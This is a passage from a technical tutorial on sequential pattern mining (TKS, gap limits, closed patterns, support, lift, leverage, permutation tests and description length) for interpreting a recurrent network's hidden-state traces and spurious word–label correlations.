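On FIFA, TSP had already run out of memory at k = 2000, where TKS took 34 seconds. On the Bible, TSP's reported time at k = 2000 is 580 seconds, more than twice its time at k = 3000. One of these two figures is probably a misprint, because a longer list should take longer to find. The times at k = 1000 are safer to rely on.

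Snake is the dataset most like a set of DeepSeer traces, since it has only 20 distinct items and each sequence repeats them many times. TKS also has its largest advantage there, 17 times at k = 1000. But Snake has only 163 sequences, while Alice's training set has 100,000. Both algorithms scaled well with the number of sequences in a separate test, which used 10% to 100% of the sentences in *Leviathan*.

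They also compared TKS with SPAM after giving SPAM the ideal minimum support for each k, which a user would not normally know. The run times were very close, so finding the threshold during the search adds little time.

### Ties

Ties are common in small sets of traces, where supports are small whole numbers, and programs can handle them differently. Tzvetkov and colleagues include every qualifying pattern with at least as much support as the k-th, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the data.

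TKS may also return more than k patterns when there are ties, but its published pseudocode doesn't guarantee that it returns all the tied patterns. Suppose k = 3 and the list holds four patterns with supports of 10, 3, 3 and 3. When a new pattern with a support of 5 arrives, the procedure deletes patterns with a support of 3 until three patterns remain, with supports of 10, 5 and 3. The two deleted patterns were as frequent as the remaining pattern with a support of 3, and the order of deletion determines which of them stays. The list still meets the formal definition of a top-3 list.

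This matters when an analyst compares two lists, since a pattern may be missing from one of them only because of the order of deletion. To recover such patterns, the analyst can take the lowest support in the TKS result and run an ordinary miner with that number as the minimum support. In the four-trace example this adds nothing, because TKS already returns all five patterns.

### Gap and length limits

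The easiest way to run TKS is through SPMF, an open-source data mining library. According to its manual page, *Mining Top-K Sequential Patterns Using the TKS Algorithm*, TKS does not limit the gap between consecutive items of a pattern unless the user sets a maximum. Without one, two consecutive items can be the first and last labels of a sentence.

The gap limit has a large effect on support. Suppose each label in a 30-label trace is drawn at random from 40 equally likely labels, so that the order means nothing. A given pair, such as 13 → 9, would still occur in about 17% of traces with no gap limit, and in about 2% if the two labels had to be adjacent. For traces of 100 labels, the figures are 72% and 6%. With long traces and few labels, the most frequent subsequences found without a gap limit may therefore show little beyond which labels are common.

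It also affects what Alice can conclude from "!!!". Wang and colleagues give neither k nor a gap limit where they describe this step. If they used the defaults, three exclamation marks in three separate sentences of a comment could match the same pattern as "!!!", as long as the network passed through the same states. Alice would have to read the matching comments to check whether this happened.

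In the four traces, banning gaps lowers the support of A → B from 3 to 2, because T2 has a C between the A and the B. B → C keeps its support of 3. The top three patterns, including ties, are now B, A, C and B → C. The list no longer includes A → B, which was its only pattern describing what follows A.

Programs differ in how they count gaps. In SPMF, a maximum gap of 1 means the items must be adjacent, and a maximum of 2 allows one item between them. This matches the gap limit in the earlier example about "stupid", then "to". In *Given, When, Then, Again* (2026), a gap of at most 1 allows one item in between, so using the same limit in both settings would allow a different number of items between matches.

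Gap limits also weaken the Apriori property. With no gaps allowed, the trace A C B contains A → C → B but not A → B, so a pattern can have higher support than the same pattern with a middle item removed. Adding an item at the end still never raises support. A version of TKS with a gap limit therefore needs to build the precedence map without the limit. It also needs to turn off the shortcut that extends A → C only with labels that had enough support when added to A. Otherwise it would discard B after testing A → B and never reach A → C → B.

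Gap limits also take extra work to check. Without one, an algorithm that projects the database needs to keep only the pattern's first match in each trace, because the earliest match leaves the most room for what follows. With a limit, it has to keep every match, because the first may be too far from the next item while a later one is close enough. *A global Constraint for mining Sequential Patterns with GAP constraint* (2015) reports that this list of matches can become very large for long sequences, such as proteins, and checking the limit then takes a lot of computation.

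Minimum length is just as important as the gap limit, because short patterns tend to have higher support. A pattern can't be more frequent than any single label in it, so a top-20 list from a 40-state network may consist mostly of single labels. If the analyst asks for patterns of at least two items in the four traces, with k = 3, the top patterns are A → B and B → C with a support of 3, followed by A → C and A → B → C, tied for third with a support of 2. SPMF's version of TKS accepts a minimum length, a maximum length and a set of items that every pattern must contain.

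The four traces look like this in SPMF's input format, with A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3. The number −1 ends a position and −2 ends a trace:

```
1 -1 2 -1 3 -1 -2
1 -1 3 -1 2 -1 3 -1 -2
1 -1 2 -1 -2
2 -1 3 -1 -2
```

The following command asks for the top three patterns of two to five items, with no required items and no gaps:

```
java -jar spmf.jar run TKS traces.txt output.txt 3 2 5 "" 1
```

The format takes positive whole numbers, while scikit-learn numbers its clusters from 0, so the analyst should add 1 to every label. The library also accepts plain text, but it splits the text into sentences at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks and treats each word as an item. Mining Alice's comments this way could never find "!!!" or "???", and the items would be words instead of the network's tokens.

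### Counting traces or counting occurrences

C occurs four times across the four traces but appears in only three of them, because T2 contains it twice. It ties with B for first place by number of occurrences and comes second by support.

In *Computing n-Gram Statistics in MapReduce*, Berberich and Bedathur (2012) count unbroken phrases in large text collections. They call the two numbers collection frequency and document frequency, and note that work on language more commonly uses collection frequency, while sequence mining uses document frequency. An analyst who compares a phrase count from a text tool with a support from SPMF may therefore be comparing different quantities.

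Occurrences are easy to define for an unbroken phrase but harder to define when gaps are allowed. T2 is A C B C, and the pattern A → C matches it in two ways, with the same A and either C. If both matches count, A → C has two occurrences in a trace where A has one. Extending the pattern has then raised its count, which violates the Apriori property. One way to restore the property is to require that each occurrence end before the next one begins, which gives A → C a count of one in T2.

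*NSPG-Miner* (2025) describes ignoring repeats as a disadvantage of traditional sequence mining. It also says that combining repeats with gap limits makes mining harder, because computing support is then itself a pattern-matching problem.

Support seems the better choice for Alice's comments. Someone who types 200 exclamation marks in a row produces 198 occurrences of "!!!", and a few such people could put the pattern at the top of a list ranked by occurrences.

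Support barely distinguishes short patterns when there are only a few very long traces, because nearly every trace contains nearly every short pattern and the supports are all close to the maximum. The analyst can count occurrences instead, or cut each trace into windows of, for example, 50 labels and treat each window as a sequence. Cutting loses any occurrence of a pattern that crosses a cut, and longer windows give higher supports, so any report of the results should include the window length along with k and the gap limit.

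### Closed and maximal patterns

In the example, every trace that contains A also contains A → B, so listing A as well adds no information about these four traces. A pattern is closed if every longer pattern that contains it has lower support. Of the five patterns, B is closed because its support of 4 is higher than that of any longer pattern. A → B and B → C are also closed, but A and C are not.

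Keeping only the closed patterns loses no information, because the support of any other frequent pattern equals the highest support among the closed patterns that contain it. For A, that is 3, the support of A → B.

A frequent pattern is maximal if no longer pattern that contains it reaches the minimum support. With a minimum of 3, the maximal patterns are A → B and B → C. We can infer from them that B is frequent, but not that its support is 4. The list is also sensitive to the minimum. If the analyst lowers it to 2, A → B → C becomes the only maximal pattern, because it is now frequent and contains every other frequent pattern. The closed patterns at a minimum of 2 are B, A → B, B → C and A → B → C.

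A top-k search for closed patterns can miss correct results if it raises the minimum support too early. Suppose k = 2 and the search raises the minimum to 5 after finding two patterns with that support. If a longer pattern with a support of 5 turns up later and contains both, only one closed pattern remains, and the search may already have discarded the real second entry. To avoid this, Tzvetkov and colleagues' TSP algorithm compares the sets of traces in which patterns occur. If a new pattern occurs in exactly the same traces as one already in the list, TSP may keep it for the time being but doesn't use it to raise the minimum.

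SPMF's *Mining Top-K Sequential Patterns Using the TSP Algorithm* says that the library has only the version of TSP that returns all patterns, closed or not. TKS also returns both kinds. The analyst can remove the non-closed patterns afterwards, and the result is correct as long as the original list includes all the ties and there is no maximum pattern length. The filtered list will usually have fewer than k entries, as in the example, where five patterns shrink to three.

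On large databases, the closed filter keeps some nearly redundant patterns, because it removes a pattern only if a longer one containing it has exactly the same support. If A occurs in 3,000 traces and A → B in 2,999 of them, both are closed, so a single unusual comment keeps A on the list. The maximal filter would remove A, but it would also remove a short pattern that occurs in 30,000 traces if some longer version of it just reaches the minimum support.

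Both filters keep the longer pattern, which isn't always the right choice for explaining a network. If every trace with A also has a later B, we can't tell from the data whether the network responds to A alone or to both. An analyst who sees only A → B may assume that B matters. The 2017 survey by Fournier-Viger and colleagues describes the opposite choice, generator patterns, which contain no shorter pattern with the same support. A generator filter would keep A and drop A → B. It seems sensible to look at both versions before designing an experiment, since the shorter pattern is easier to change without disturbing the rest of the sentence.

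### Larger corpora

An analyst who doesn't need gaps can often do without TKS. *Given, When, Then, Again* works with software tests written as steps in plain language. It groups similar steps into numbered clusters, so each test becomes a list of cluster numbers, much like a DeepSeer trace. It then counts every unbroken run of 2 to 18 numbers and applies a closed filter. It uses plain counting because the lists are short and the method is easy to run in parallel and "trivially correct". It uses PrefixSpan, the projection algorithm TSP builds on, only to check for runs that one extra step interrupts.

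The same approach would work for Alice. A trace of 30 labels has 110 unbroken runs of two to five labels, so 100,000 traces have 11 million, which an ordinary laptop can count. The program just has to count each run at most once per trace.

Allowing gaps makes the number of subsequences grow quickly with the length of the text. A document of 1,000 tokens has 999 pairs of adjacent tokens. It has 4,985 pairs if the second token can be up to five positions after the first, and 499,500 if there is no limit. The same document has 998 triples of adjacent tokens, and about 166 million triples if there is no limit on gaps.

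Work on very large text collections has therefore concentrated on unbroken phrases. Berberich and Bedathur counted them in 1.8 million New York Times articles and 50 million web pages because the phrase counts published by Google and Microsoft stopped at five words, which left out many quotations, idioms and song lyrics. Methods based on the Apriori property did poorly when the search included long or rare phrases. One of them has to read the whole collection again for each phrase length, even if few phrases of that length are frequent. A method that sorts the text by its endings (the stretches that run from a given word onwards) was up to 12 times faster.

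Training sets for language models are even larger. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index for collections of a trillion tokens. It lists every position in the collection, sorted by the text that begins there, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other. A program can find the first and last copy by binary search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens, and the distance between them gives the count. The index needs 7 terabytes for a trillion tokens. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text and indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds.

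Unlike TKS, these indexes count the occurrences of a phrase that the user supplies, so they can't list the most frequent patterns by themselves. They are useful as a second step, after an analyst has mined a small sample for frequent patterns. The analyst could take a phrase such as "stupid enough to" from the results and look up how common it is in the full training data. Patterns with gaps are harder to look up, because their copies don't begin with the same text and so aren't next to each other in the sorted list.

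The indexes also cover only text, so they can't be used to count patterns of hidden states. Counting those requires running the network over the collection and labeling every token. For a trillion tokens and 40 labels, the TKS bit vectors alone would take 5 terabytes, and running a large model over that much text would cost far more than storing them.

In practice, an analyst of a large model will mine a sample, which is accurate enough for common patterns. If a pattern occurs in 1% of documents, its support in a random sample of 100,000 documents will usually be between 0.94% and 1.06%. But a pattern that occurs in one document in a million will most likely be missing from the sample, even though a collection of a billion documents contains a thousand examples for the model to learn from.

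## Ranking patterns by frequency and by other measures

TKS returns the patterns with the highest support, but these are often the least informative. Smit mined FEVER, a collection of about 98,000 factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia, in which "and" has a support of 78% and "the" has 70%. "Exclusively" has a support of 0.31%, or about 300 examples, but it is much more useful to an analyst. Every claim with "is exclusively" had the human label "refuted", and the model predicted "refuted" for 99% of them.

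(Claims as short as "Paris Hilton is not a recording artist" rarely contain "and", so Smit's counts probably include the Wikipedia evidence too.)

### What support favours

Ranking by support puts short patterns first. In Smit's data, support falls from 58% for "is" to 18% for "is an", 11% for "is an American" and 1.8% for "is an American actor". The most frequent two-token phrase, a comma followed by "and", has a support of 35%, and seven single words have higher support.

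Setting a minimum length removes single words, but the list then fills with parts of longer patterns. Smit's tables include "the United" (7%), "United States" (6%), "the United States" (5%), "in the United" (3%) and "in the United States" (2.6%), so one country takes five places. A closed filter would keep all five because their supports differ.

The third problem is items that are common everywhere. Petitjean, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Skopus*, treated each sentence of *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* as a sequence and mined it with gaps allowed. These are the five most frequent patterns:

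| Pattern | Support |
|---|---|
| "and", then "and" | 13% |
| "and", then "to" | 9.8% |
| "to", then "and" | 9.1% |
| "of", then "and" | 8.6% |
| "and", then "of" | 8.0% |

"And" followed later by "to" is about as common as "to" followed later by "and", so word order explains very little of how common either pattern is. In a set of traces, the abstract states that correspond to "and" are those the network passes through in almost every sentence. Patterns built from such states will have high support whether or not the network treats them as a unit.

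### Confidence, lift and leverage

If each sequence has a label, the analyst can ask how a pattern relates to the label instead of how common the pattern is. For a pattern p and a label y, the usual measures are

confidence = P(y | p)

lift = P(y | p) / P(y)

leverage = P(p and y) − P(p) · P(y)

Confidence is the share of sequences containing the pattern that also have the label. Lift divides this by the label's share of all sequences, so a lift of 1 means the label is as common among sequences with the pattern as among all sequences. Leverage is the share of sequences that have both the pattern and the label, minus the share expected if the two were independent.

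The table shows these measures for three phrases from Smit's thesis, calculated with the human labels. In FEVER, 27% of the claims are refuted and 73% are supported.

| Phrase and label | Support | Confidence | Lift | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is not a", refuted | 0.63% | 100% | 3.7 | 0.46 points |
| "does not have", refuted | 0.15% | 100% | 3.7 | 0.11 points |
| "there is a", supported | 0.74% | 100% | 1.4 | 0.20 points |

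(Smit gives a support of 0.69% for "there is" and 0.74% for "there is a". One of these must be wrong, because a phrase can't be rarer than a longer phrase that contains it.)

Confidence doesn't distinguish the three phrases. Lift ranks "there is a" below the other two because most claims are supported anyway, which limits the lift of any phrase for "supported" to 1/0.73, or about 1.4. Lift gives "is not a" and "does not have" the same score, although "is not a" is four times as common. Leverage separates them. In a set of 98,000 claims, "is not a" appears in about 450 more refuted claims than expected by chance, and "does not have" in about 110 more.

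Lift overstates the importance of rare patterns. A word that occurs once, in a refuted claim, also has a lift of 3.7. Leverage favors common patterns, so a hypothetical word that occurs in 20% of claims, 32% of them refuted, has a lift of only 1.2 but a leverage of 1 point, more than twice that of "is not a". It seems best to report both, along with the number of sequences.

To describe a model, the analyst should use the model's predictions instead of human labels, including when computing P(y). Smit's model predicted "supported" for 90% of claims containing "there is a". The lift is 1.2 if the model predicts "supported" for 73% of all claims, and 1.1 if it does so for 80%.

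### Was "quarters" a spurious correlation?

Alice attributes one of the classifier's mistakes to the word "quarters", which appears in 27 positive training sentences and 1 negative one. Wang and colleagues present this as a possible spurious correlation, but the base rate makes these counts weak evidence for one.

The training set has 92,062 positive sentences out of 100,000. If "quarters" had nothing to do with tone, the expected number of positive sentences among 28 would be

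28 × 0.92062 = 25.8

Alice found 27, only 1.2 more. The probability of finding at least 27 is the sum of two cases:

- All 28 are positive: 0.92062^28 = 9.9%
- Exactly 27 are positive: 28 × 0.92062^27 × 0.07938 = 23.8%

The total is about 34%, and the lift is only 1.05.

Even if all 28 sentences had been positive, the association would not have been significant at the usual 5% level, because that result would occur by chance 10% of the time. A word would have to appear in at least 37 sentences, all positive, to reach that level. An association with negative sentences is much easier to detect. If 14 of the 28 sentences had been negative, the lift for "negative" would have been 6.3.

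Alice's second piece of evidence is that the running prediction is usually positive in state 22, the abstract state linked to "quarters". But DeepSeer's diagram has more positive states than negative ones, and the positive ones are much larger, so an unrelated word would probably lead to a positive state too.

The label counts don't support the explanation, and Alice's plan to collect more sentences containing "quarters" may not fix anything. The classifier may still be responding to "quarters", since the running prediction changed at that word and a network can learn from a coincidence in its training data. Or it may drift back towards "positive" after any neutral word, because most of its training sentences were positive.

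### Are all correlations between words and labels spurious?

The calculation above treats 92% as the normal rate. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue for a much stricter standard. They say that in a language understanding task no single word should carry information about the label. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if, for every word x and label y,

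P(y | x) = 1 / (number of labels)

Any departure from an even split between positive and negative sentences is an artifact of how people collected the data. Almost every word in Alice's training set departs from it, because 92% of the set is positive. Whether "quarters" looks suspicious therefore depends almost entirely on the baseline. Of the 28 sentences that contain it, 27 are positive, which would be a one-in-nine-million event against a baseline of 50% but is unsurprising against 92%.

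Gardner and colleagues measure the departure with a z-statistic, the number of standard errors between the observed share p̂ and the baseline p₀ for a word that occurs n times:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

They applied it to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The three labels are about equally common, so p₀ is 1/3. They tested 28,000 words, and at a 1% error rate about 280 would be flagged by chance. To prevent this, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests and so raises the required z to about 5. A word that occurs 100 times must then appear with one label at least 57% of the time to count as an artifact, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%.

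Earlier studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of lift, and so mostly found words with extreme shares. The z-test also found common words with slight biases, such as "for" and "to" (associated with "neutral") and "there" and "near" (associated with "entailment").

Slight biases are hard to avoid. Suppose people collecting reviews discard a fraction r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". The share of positive reviews among those with "amazing" then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r), so discarding one in ten gives 52.6%. This would go unnoticed in 100 reviews, but after about 9,000 it would be statistically significant under a test as strict as the one for SNLI. The bias is the same at every dataset size and only becomes easier to detect as the dataset grows, although Gardner and colleagues conclude that larger datasets will have more artifacts.

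These biases affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model assigned the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for "entailment", 7.9 for "neutral" and 12.5 for "contradiction". They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how the model treats the words in a sentence.

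Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept much of this but doubt that balancing the data solves the problem. Their toy training set has four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set passes the test. But a model could memorise the pairs and classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would remove the only remaining signal, leaving the model nothing to learn.

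They also argue that some correlations are worth keeping. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about a situation should assume they are, despite the exceptions. Gardner and colleagues similarly concede that the correlation with "amazing" is useful if the goal is just to classify reviews accurately.

The strict standard is hard to apply to mined patterns. Every pattern of two or more tokens is a combination of words, so extending the argument as Schwartz and Stanovsky describe would make all of them spurious, including "not good". They also list an alternative definition that is more useful for explaining a model, in which a feature is spurious if it works on some examples but does not hold in general. An analyst can check that on new data.

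Gardner and colleagues' work is also relevant to Alice's plan to rebalance her data. They studied datasets in which people had slightly edited and relabelled texts. In a set of yes/no questions, the edits changed the label somewhat less than half the time, and most word–label correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many correlations as the originals. This makes sense because a word that appeared mostly in positive reviews, if left in place by the edits, then appears mostly in negative ones.

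### How much support should one expect?

Many sets of traces have no useful labels, but an analyst can still compare a pattern's support with an expected value. Multiplying the supports of the parts gives a simple estimate, but it ignores order and sequence length. For example, if A and B each occur in half of the sequences, the estimated support for A → B is a quarter, even though some sequences with both will have B first and a sequence of length one can't contain both.

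Petitjean and colleagues avoid these problems by comparing a pattern with other orderings of the same items. For two items, the expected support is the average of the two orders:

expected(A → B) = (sup(A → B) + sup(B → A)) / 2

A pattern's leverage is its actual support minus its expected support. In *Tom Sawyer*, "and" followed by "to" has a support of 9.8% and an expected support of 9.45%, so its leverage is 0.35 percentage points. In 788 abstracts from a machine learning journal, "paper" comes before "algorithm" in 174 and after it in 80. The expected number with "paper" first is 127, so the leverage of that order is 47 abstracts, or 6 percentage points.

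For longer patterns, the method splits the pattern into two parts in every possible way. For each split, it averages the supports of all the ways to interleave the two parts. It uses the highest of these averages as the expected support, because a pattern is not interesting if any pair of its parts can explain its frequency. For example, A → B → C has a support of 2 in the four traces from the previous section (A B C, A C B C, A B and B C).

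| Parts | Interleavings and their supports | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and B → C | ABC 2, BAC 0, BCA 0 | 0.67 |
| B and A → C | BAC 0, ABC 2, ACB 1 | 1 |
| C and A → B | CAB 0, ACB 1, ABC 2 | 1 |

The expected support is 1, so the leverage is 2 − 1 = 1. A → B and B → C both have a support of 3, but A → B has a leverage of 1.5 and B → C has a leverage of 1. Their leverages differ because B never comes before A, while C comes before B in one trace.

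Petitjean and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 artificial sequences in which they had planted patterns. With five planted patterns, the top 20 by leverage included all five and the top 20 by support included none. With seven, the leverage list included six and the support list one. With eight, the leverage list included only two. One reason is that parts of planted patterns also score well and take up places in the list. When the team planted a single four-item pattern in 19% of the sequences, it ranked first by leverage and 92nd by support.

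The search is slower than TKS-style mining because leverage doesn't obey the Apriori property. The algorithm can skip the extensions of a pattern only if the pattern's support is below the lowest leverage in the current top k, and leverages are often small. On the artificial data, the search took between 53 minutes and 9 hours, while ranking by support took less than a second. On the abstracts, the search took 37 seconds.

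The method also misses patterns that repeat a single item, a limitation that matters for DeepSeer. Such a pattern has only one possible order, so its expected support equals its actual support and its leverage is always zero. The pattern "!", "!", "!" would never appear on the list, however common it was.

### Testing against shuffled data

Leverage measures how far a pattern's support is from an expected value, but not how often chance would produce such a gap. Petitjean and colleagues say that their method has no simple significance test. Tonon and Vandin, in *Permutation Strategies for Mining Significant Sequential Patterns*, instead shuffle the data many times and check how often a pattern is as frequent in the shuffled data as in the real data.

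Their main procedure keeps the length of every sequence and the total number of times each item occurs, and randomises everything else. If T is the number of shuffled datasets, the estimated p-value of a pattern is

p = (1 + number of shuffled datasets in which its support is at least as high) / (T + 1)

The four traces are small enough that we can calculate the exact probabilities. They contain three As, four Bs and four Cs, which can fill the 11 positions in 11,550 ways. A → B has a support of at least 3 in 184 of these arrangements, so its p-value is 1.6%.

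An analyst could instead shuffle the labels only within each trace. The last column of the table shows the results.

| Pattern | Support | p, shuffling across traces | p, shuffling within traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 3 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| B → C | 3 | 4.7% | 16.7% |
| A → B → C | 2 | 0.8% | 4.2% |

The pattern with the lowest support has the smallest p-value in both columns. The columns differ because shuffling across traces tests whether a pattern is more common than the overall label frequencies would suggest, while shuffling within traces keeps each trace's labels together and tests only their order. *SPEck* (Jenkins, Walzer-Goldfeld and Riondato, 2022) points out that there is no single set of significant patterns, because the result depends on which properties of the data the shuffling preserves.

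The analyst also has to correct for the number of patterns tested. If 10,000 patterns were all due to chance, about 500 would pass a 5% threshold. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0005%. Since the smallest possible p-value with T shuffled datasets is 1/(T + 1), the analyst would need at least 199,999 of them. For the 105 million possible patterns of up to five labels in a 40-state network, the threshold would be about one in two billion. The correction has to include every pattern that could have been frequent in the shuffled data, not only those that turned out to be frequent.

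The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between patterns. "Stupid enough" and "stupid enough to" occur in nearly the same sentences, so testing both adds little risk of a false positive beyond testing one. *Significant Pattern Mining (Westfall-Young Light)* (Llinares-López, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2015) describes searches with billions or trillions of candidates, many of them closely related, where ignoring the overlap makes real patterns harder to detect.

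Tonon and Vandin use the Westfall-Young method, which takes the overlap into account. They record the smallest p-value of any pattern in each shuffled dataset and set the threshold so that only 5% of the shuffled datasets have a p-value at or below it. The probability of reporting even one false pattern is then about 5%. *Efficient mining of the most significant patterns with permutation testing* (Pellegrina and Vandin, 2020) provides a top-k version for patterns associated with a class label. The analyst limits the length of the list by choosing k, and the method still controls the probability of reporting a false pattern.

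Drawing the shuffled datasets is a large part of the work. Tonon and Vandin make repeated random swaps to get an approximately uniform sample. Jenkins and colleagues developed exact samplers that were up to 26 times faster than approximate ones. For traces with one label per position, the analyst can pool all the labels, shuffle them and put them back into the positions.

For a network's traces, passing the test may not mean much. Consecutive hidden states tend to be similar, so a trace often stays in one cluster for several tokens, and shuffling destroys these runs. Patterns such as 9 → 9 with no gap could then be highly significant just because the network's memory changes gradually. With 100,000 traces, even a tiny difference can also be significant, so the analyst should report its size along with the p-value.

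### Comparing two classes

Grote and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the needle in the haystack*, combine a class comparison with a significance test. Their aim is to choose sequential patterns as inputs for a classifier. They use "confidence" for the share of sequences containing the first part of a pattern, A, that go on to the second part, B, and calculate it separately in each class:

δ = P(B | A, positive class) − P(B | A, negative class)

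If 80% of the positive sequences with A continue to B and only 20% of the negative ones do, δ is 0.6. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and its sign shows in which class A continues to B more often.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw ten random samples of the data, keeping the class proportions.
2. Mine each class separately in each sample and calculate δ for every pattern.
3. Test whether the size of δ is reliably above a chosen minimum, and correct for the number of patterns.
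4. Keep the patterns that pass.

They tried it on artificial sequences, records of system calls made by malicious and harmless programs, and clicks from an online shop, where the task was to predict a purchase. The table also shows how well classifiers did with different inputs. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

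| Data | Patterns tested | Patterns kept | AUC, single events | AUC, sequential patterns | AUC, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 209 | 107 | 0.907 | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| Programs | 26,751 | 23,161 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.950 |
| Shop clicks | 67 | 54 | 0.887 | 0.906 | 0.914 |

Patterns were much better than single events on the artificial data, where Grote and colleagues had made order matter, but added almost nothing on the program data. Compared with other ways of choosing patterns, δ did about as well on the artificial and shop data but worse than most on the program data. Its advantages are that its sign is easy to interpret and it uses less memory.

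The test is lenient. The artificial data had only eight informative pairs, but 107 patterns passed, presumably because many contained or overlapped with those pairs. Grote and colleagues also found that drawing more random samples lets more patterns pass. Since the samples all come from the same data, the analyst can make a pattern significant without collecting new evidence.

δ can also miss an obvious difference. Suppose A occurs in 900 of 1,000 positive sequences and 100 of 1,000 negative ones, and half of each group continue to B. Then A → B occurs in 450 positive sequences and 50 negative ones. Its confidence for the positive class, in the sense used earlier, is 90%, but δ is zero.

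### Choosing a set of patterns

Nobody can read 23,161 patterns, and every measure so far scores patterns one at a time, so near-duplicates get similar scores. Another approach is to score a whole set of patterns by how well it compresses the data. This is the minimum description length principle. The best set is the one that minimises

(bits needed to write down the patterns) + (bits needed to write the data using them)

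Suppose 100,000 traces have 30 labels each, drawn from a set of 40. With codes of equal length, each label takes log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits, and the three million labels take about 16 million bits. Now the analyst adds the unbroken pattern 13 → 9 → 9 as a 41st symbol. Each use of it replaces three symbols with one, but every symbol now takes 5.36 bits. The new symbol saves space only if the pattern occurs at least about 10,000 times.

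If 13 → 9 → 9 occurs 30,000 times, it is worth adding. The shorter pattern 13 → 9 must occur at least as often. If it occurs 32,000 times, it ranks higher by frequency, but 30,000 of those occurrences are already part of 13 → 9 → 9, and the remaining 2,000 don't justify a 42nd symbol. The set therefore includes only the longer pattern. Practical methods give shorter codes to more common symbols, which makes rarer patterns worth including, but they remove redundant patterns for the same reason.

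*More than the sum of its parts* (Fischer, 2022) uses this principle to find small sets of rules in tables of yes/no data, including records of which neurons in a network are active. Fischer found that many existing methods return millions of redundant or spurious patterns. Petitjean and colleagues describe similar methods for sequences. These build the set with a heuristic search, so they may miss a better one.

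Compression is also biased towards common patterns. A phrase like "of the" may save a lot of space even if it is unrelated to the model's predictions. An analyst who cares about predictions could first use lift or leverage to remove patterns unrelated to those predictions, then choose a compact set from the rest.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
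| How many sequences contain the pattern? | Support | Favours short patterns and common items |
| How often does the label occur when the pattern does? | Confidence | Ignores how common the label is |
| How many times more common is the label when the pattern occurs? | Lift | Exaggerates rare patterns |
| How many more sequences have both than one would expect? | Leverage | Favours common patterns |
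| Is a word's link to a label larger than chance would explain? | z-test against a baseline | Depends on the baseline |
| Is this order more common than other orders of the same items? | Leverage as defined by Petitjean and colleagues | Always zero for repeats of one item |
| Would shuffled data give such a high support? | Permutation p-value, corrected for the number of patterns | Depends on what the shuffling preserves |
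| Does the start of a pattern lead to different endings in two classes? | δ, from Grote and colleagues | Ignores how common the start is in each class |
| Which small set of patterns best summarises the data? | Description length | May choose patterns unrelated to the output |

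## Picking out patterns that change predictions or accompany errors

DeepSeer ranks patterns by frequency alone, without any measure that corrects for chance or for common items. It tries to make the ranking useful by restricting which patterns can enter each of two lists. The list of influential patterns contains pieces of traces cut where the running prediction changes. The other list contains error-only patterns, which Wang and colleagues call possible buggy patterns.

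### Cutting traces where the prediction changes

Take an invented comment, with invented states and running predictions:

| Token | he | is | stupid | enough | to | believe | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 4 | 4 | 39 | 39 | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Running prediction | + | + | − | − | − | + | + |

The prediction changes at "stupid" and again at "believe", so DeepSeer cuts the trace at those two words into 4 → 4, 39 → 39 → 17 and 8 → 8. It cuts the trace of every training sentence this way and sorts the pieces by frequency. The middle piece would appear in the list as "stupid enough to", one of the patterns Alice sees.

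Each cut is evidence about the classifier because adding one token changed its answer. For example, "he is" and "he is stupid" differ only by the last token and get different answers. This is more than an association, but it only applies to unfinished comments, and the answer may change again before the comment ends.

A trace with two changes yields three pieces. Oddly, as Wang and colleagues describe the method, the first piece (4 → 4) goes into the list of influential patterns even though it comes before any change. A comment whose prediction never changes also yields one piece, the whole trace. They don't say whether a cut falls before or after the token that changes the prediction. The piece "stupid enough to" suggests before, since cutting after that token would produce "he is stupid", "enough to believe" and "it".

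Counting whole pieces also favours brief changes in the prediction. Suppose 100 comments contain "stupid enough to", and the prediction turns negative at "stupid" in all of them. In 30 comments it turns positive again straight after "to", which gives 30 copies of the same piece. In the other 70 it stays negative until the end, so each piece includes the rest of the comment and few of them match. The pattern gets a count of 30, all from comments in which the phrase didn't determine the final answer. An analyst can avoid this by counting only the first few labels after each change.

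### Choosing phrases by predicted probability

A cut also doesn't reflect how much a probability changes. In a two-class problem, a rise in the probability of "negative" from 49% to 51% produces a cut, but a rise from 51% to 99% doesn't.

Gupta and Schütze (2018), in *LISA*, used the probability itself. Their recurrent network reads a sentence with two marked nouns and chooses among 19 relations, such as cause and effect. They gave it longer and longer beginnings of each sentence and recorded the probability of the correct relation. For "demolition was the cause of terror", the figures were:

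| Last token read | Probability of "cause and effect" |
|---|---|
| demolition | 0.25 |
| was | 0.30 |
| the | 0.35 |
| cause | 0.39 |
| of | 0.77 |
| marker that opens the second noun | 0.98 |
| terror | 1.00 |

LISA extracts the phrase at which the probability first reaches 0.5. In this sentence that happens at "of". The network receives each word together with its neighbours, so the extracted phrase is "cause of" plus the marker.

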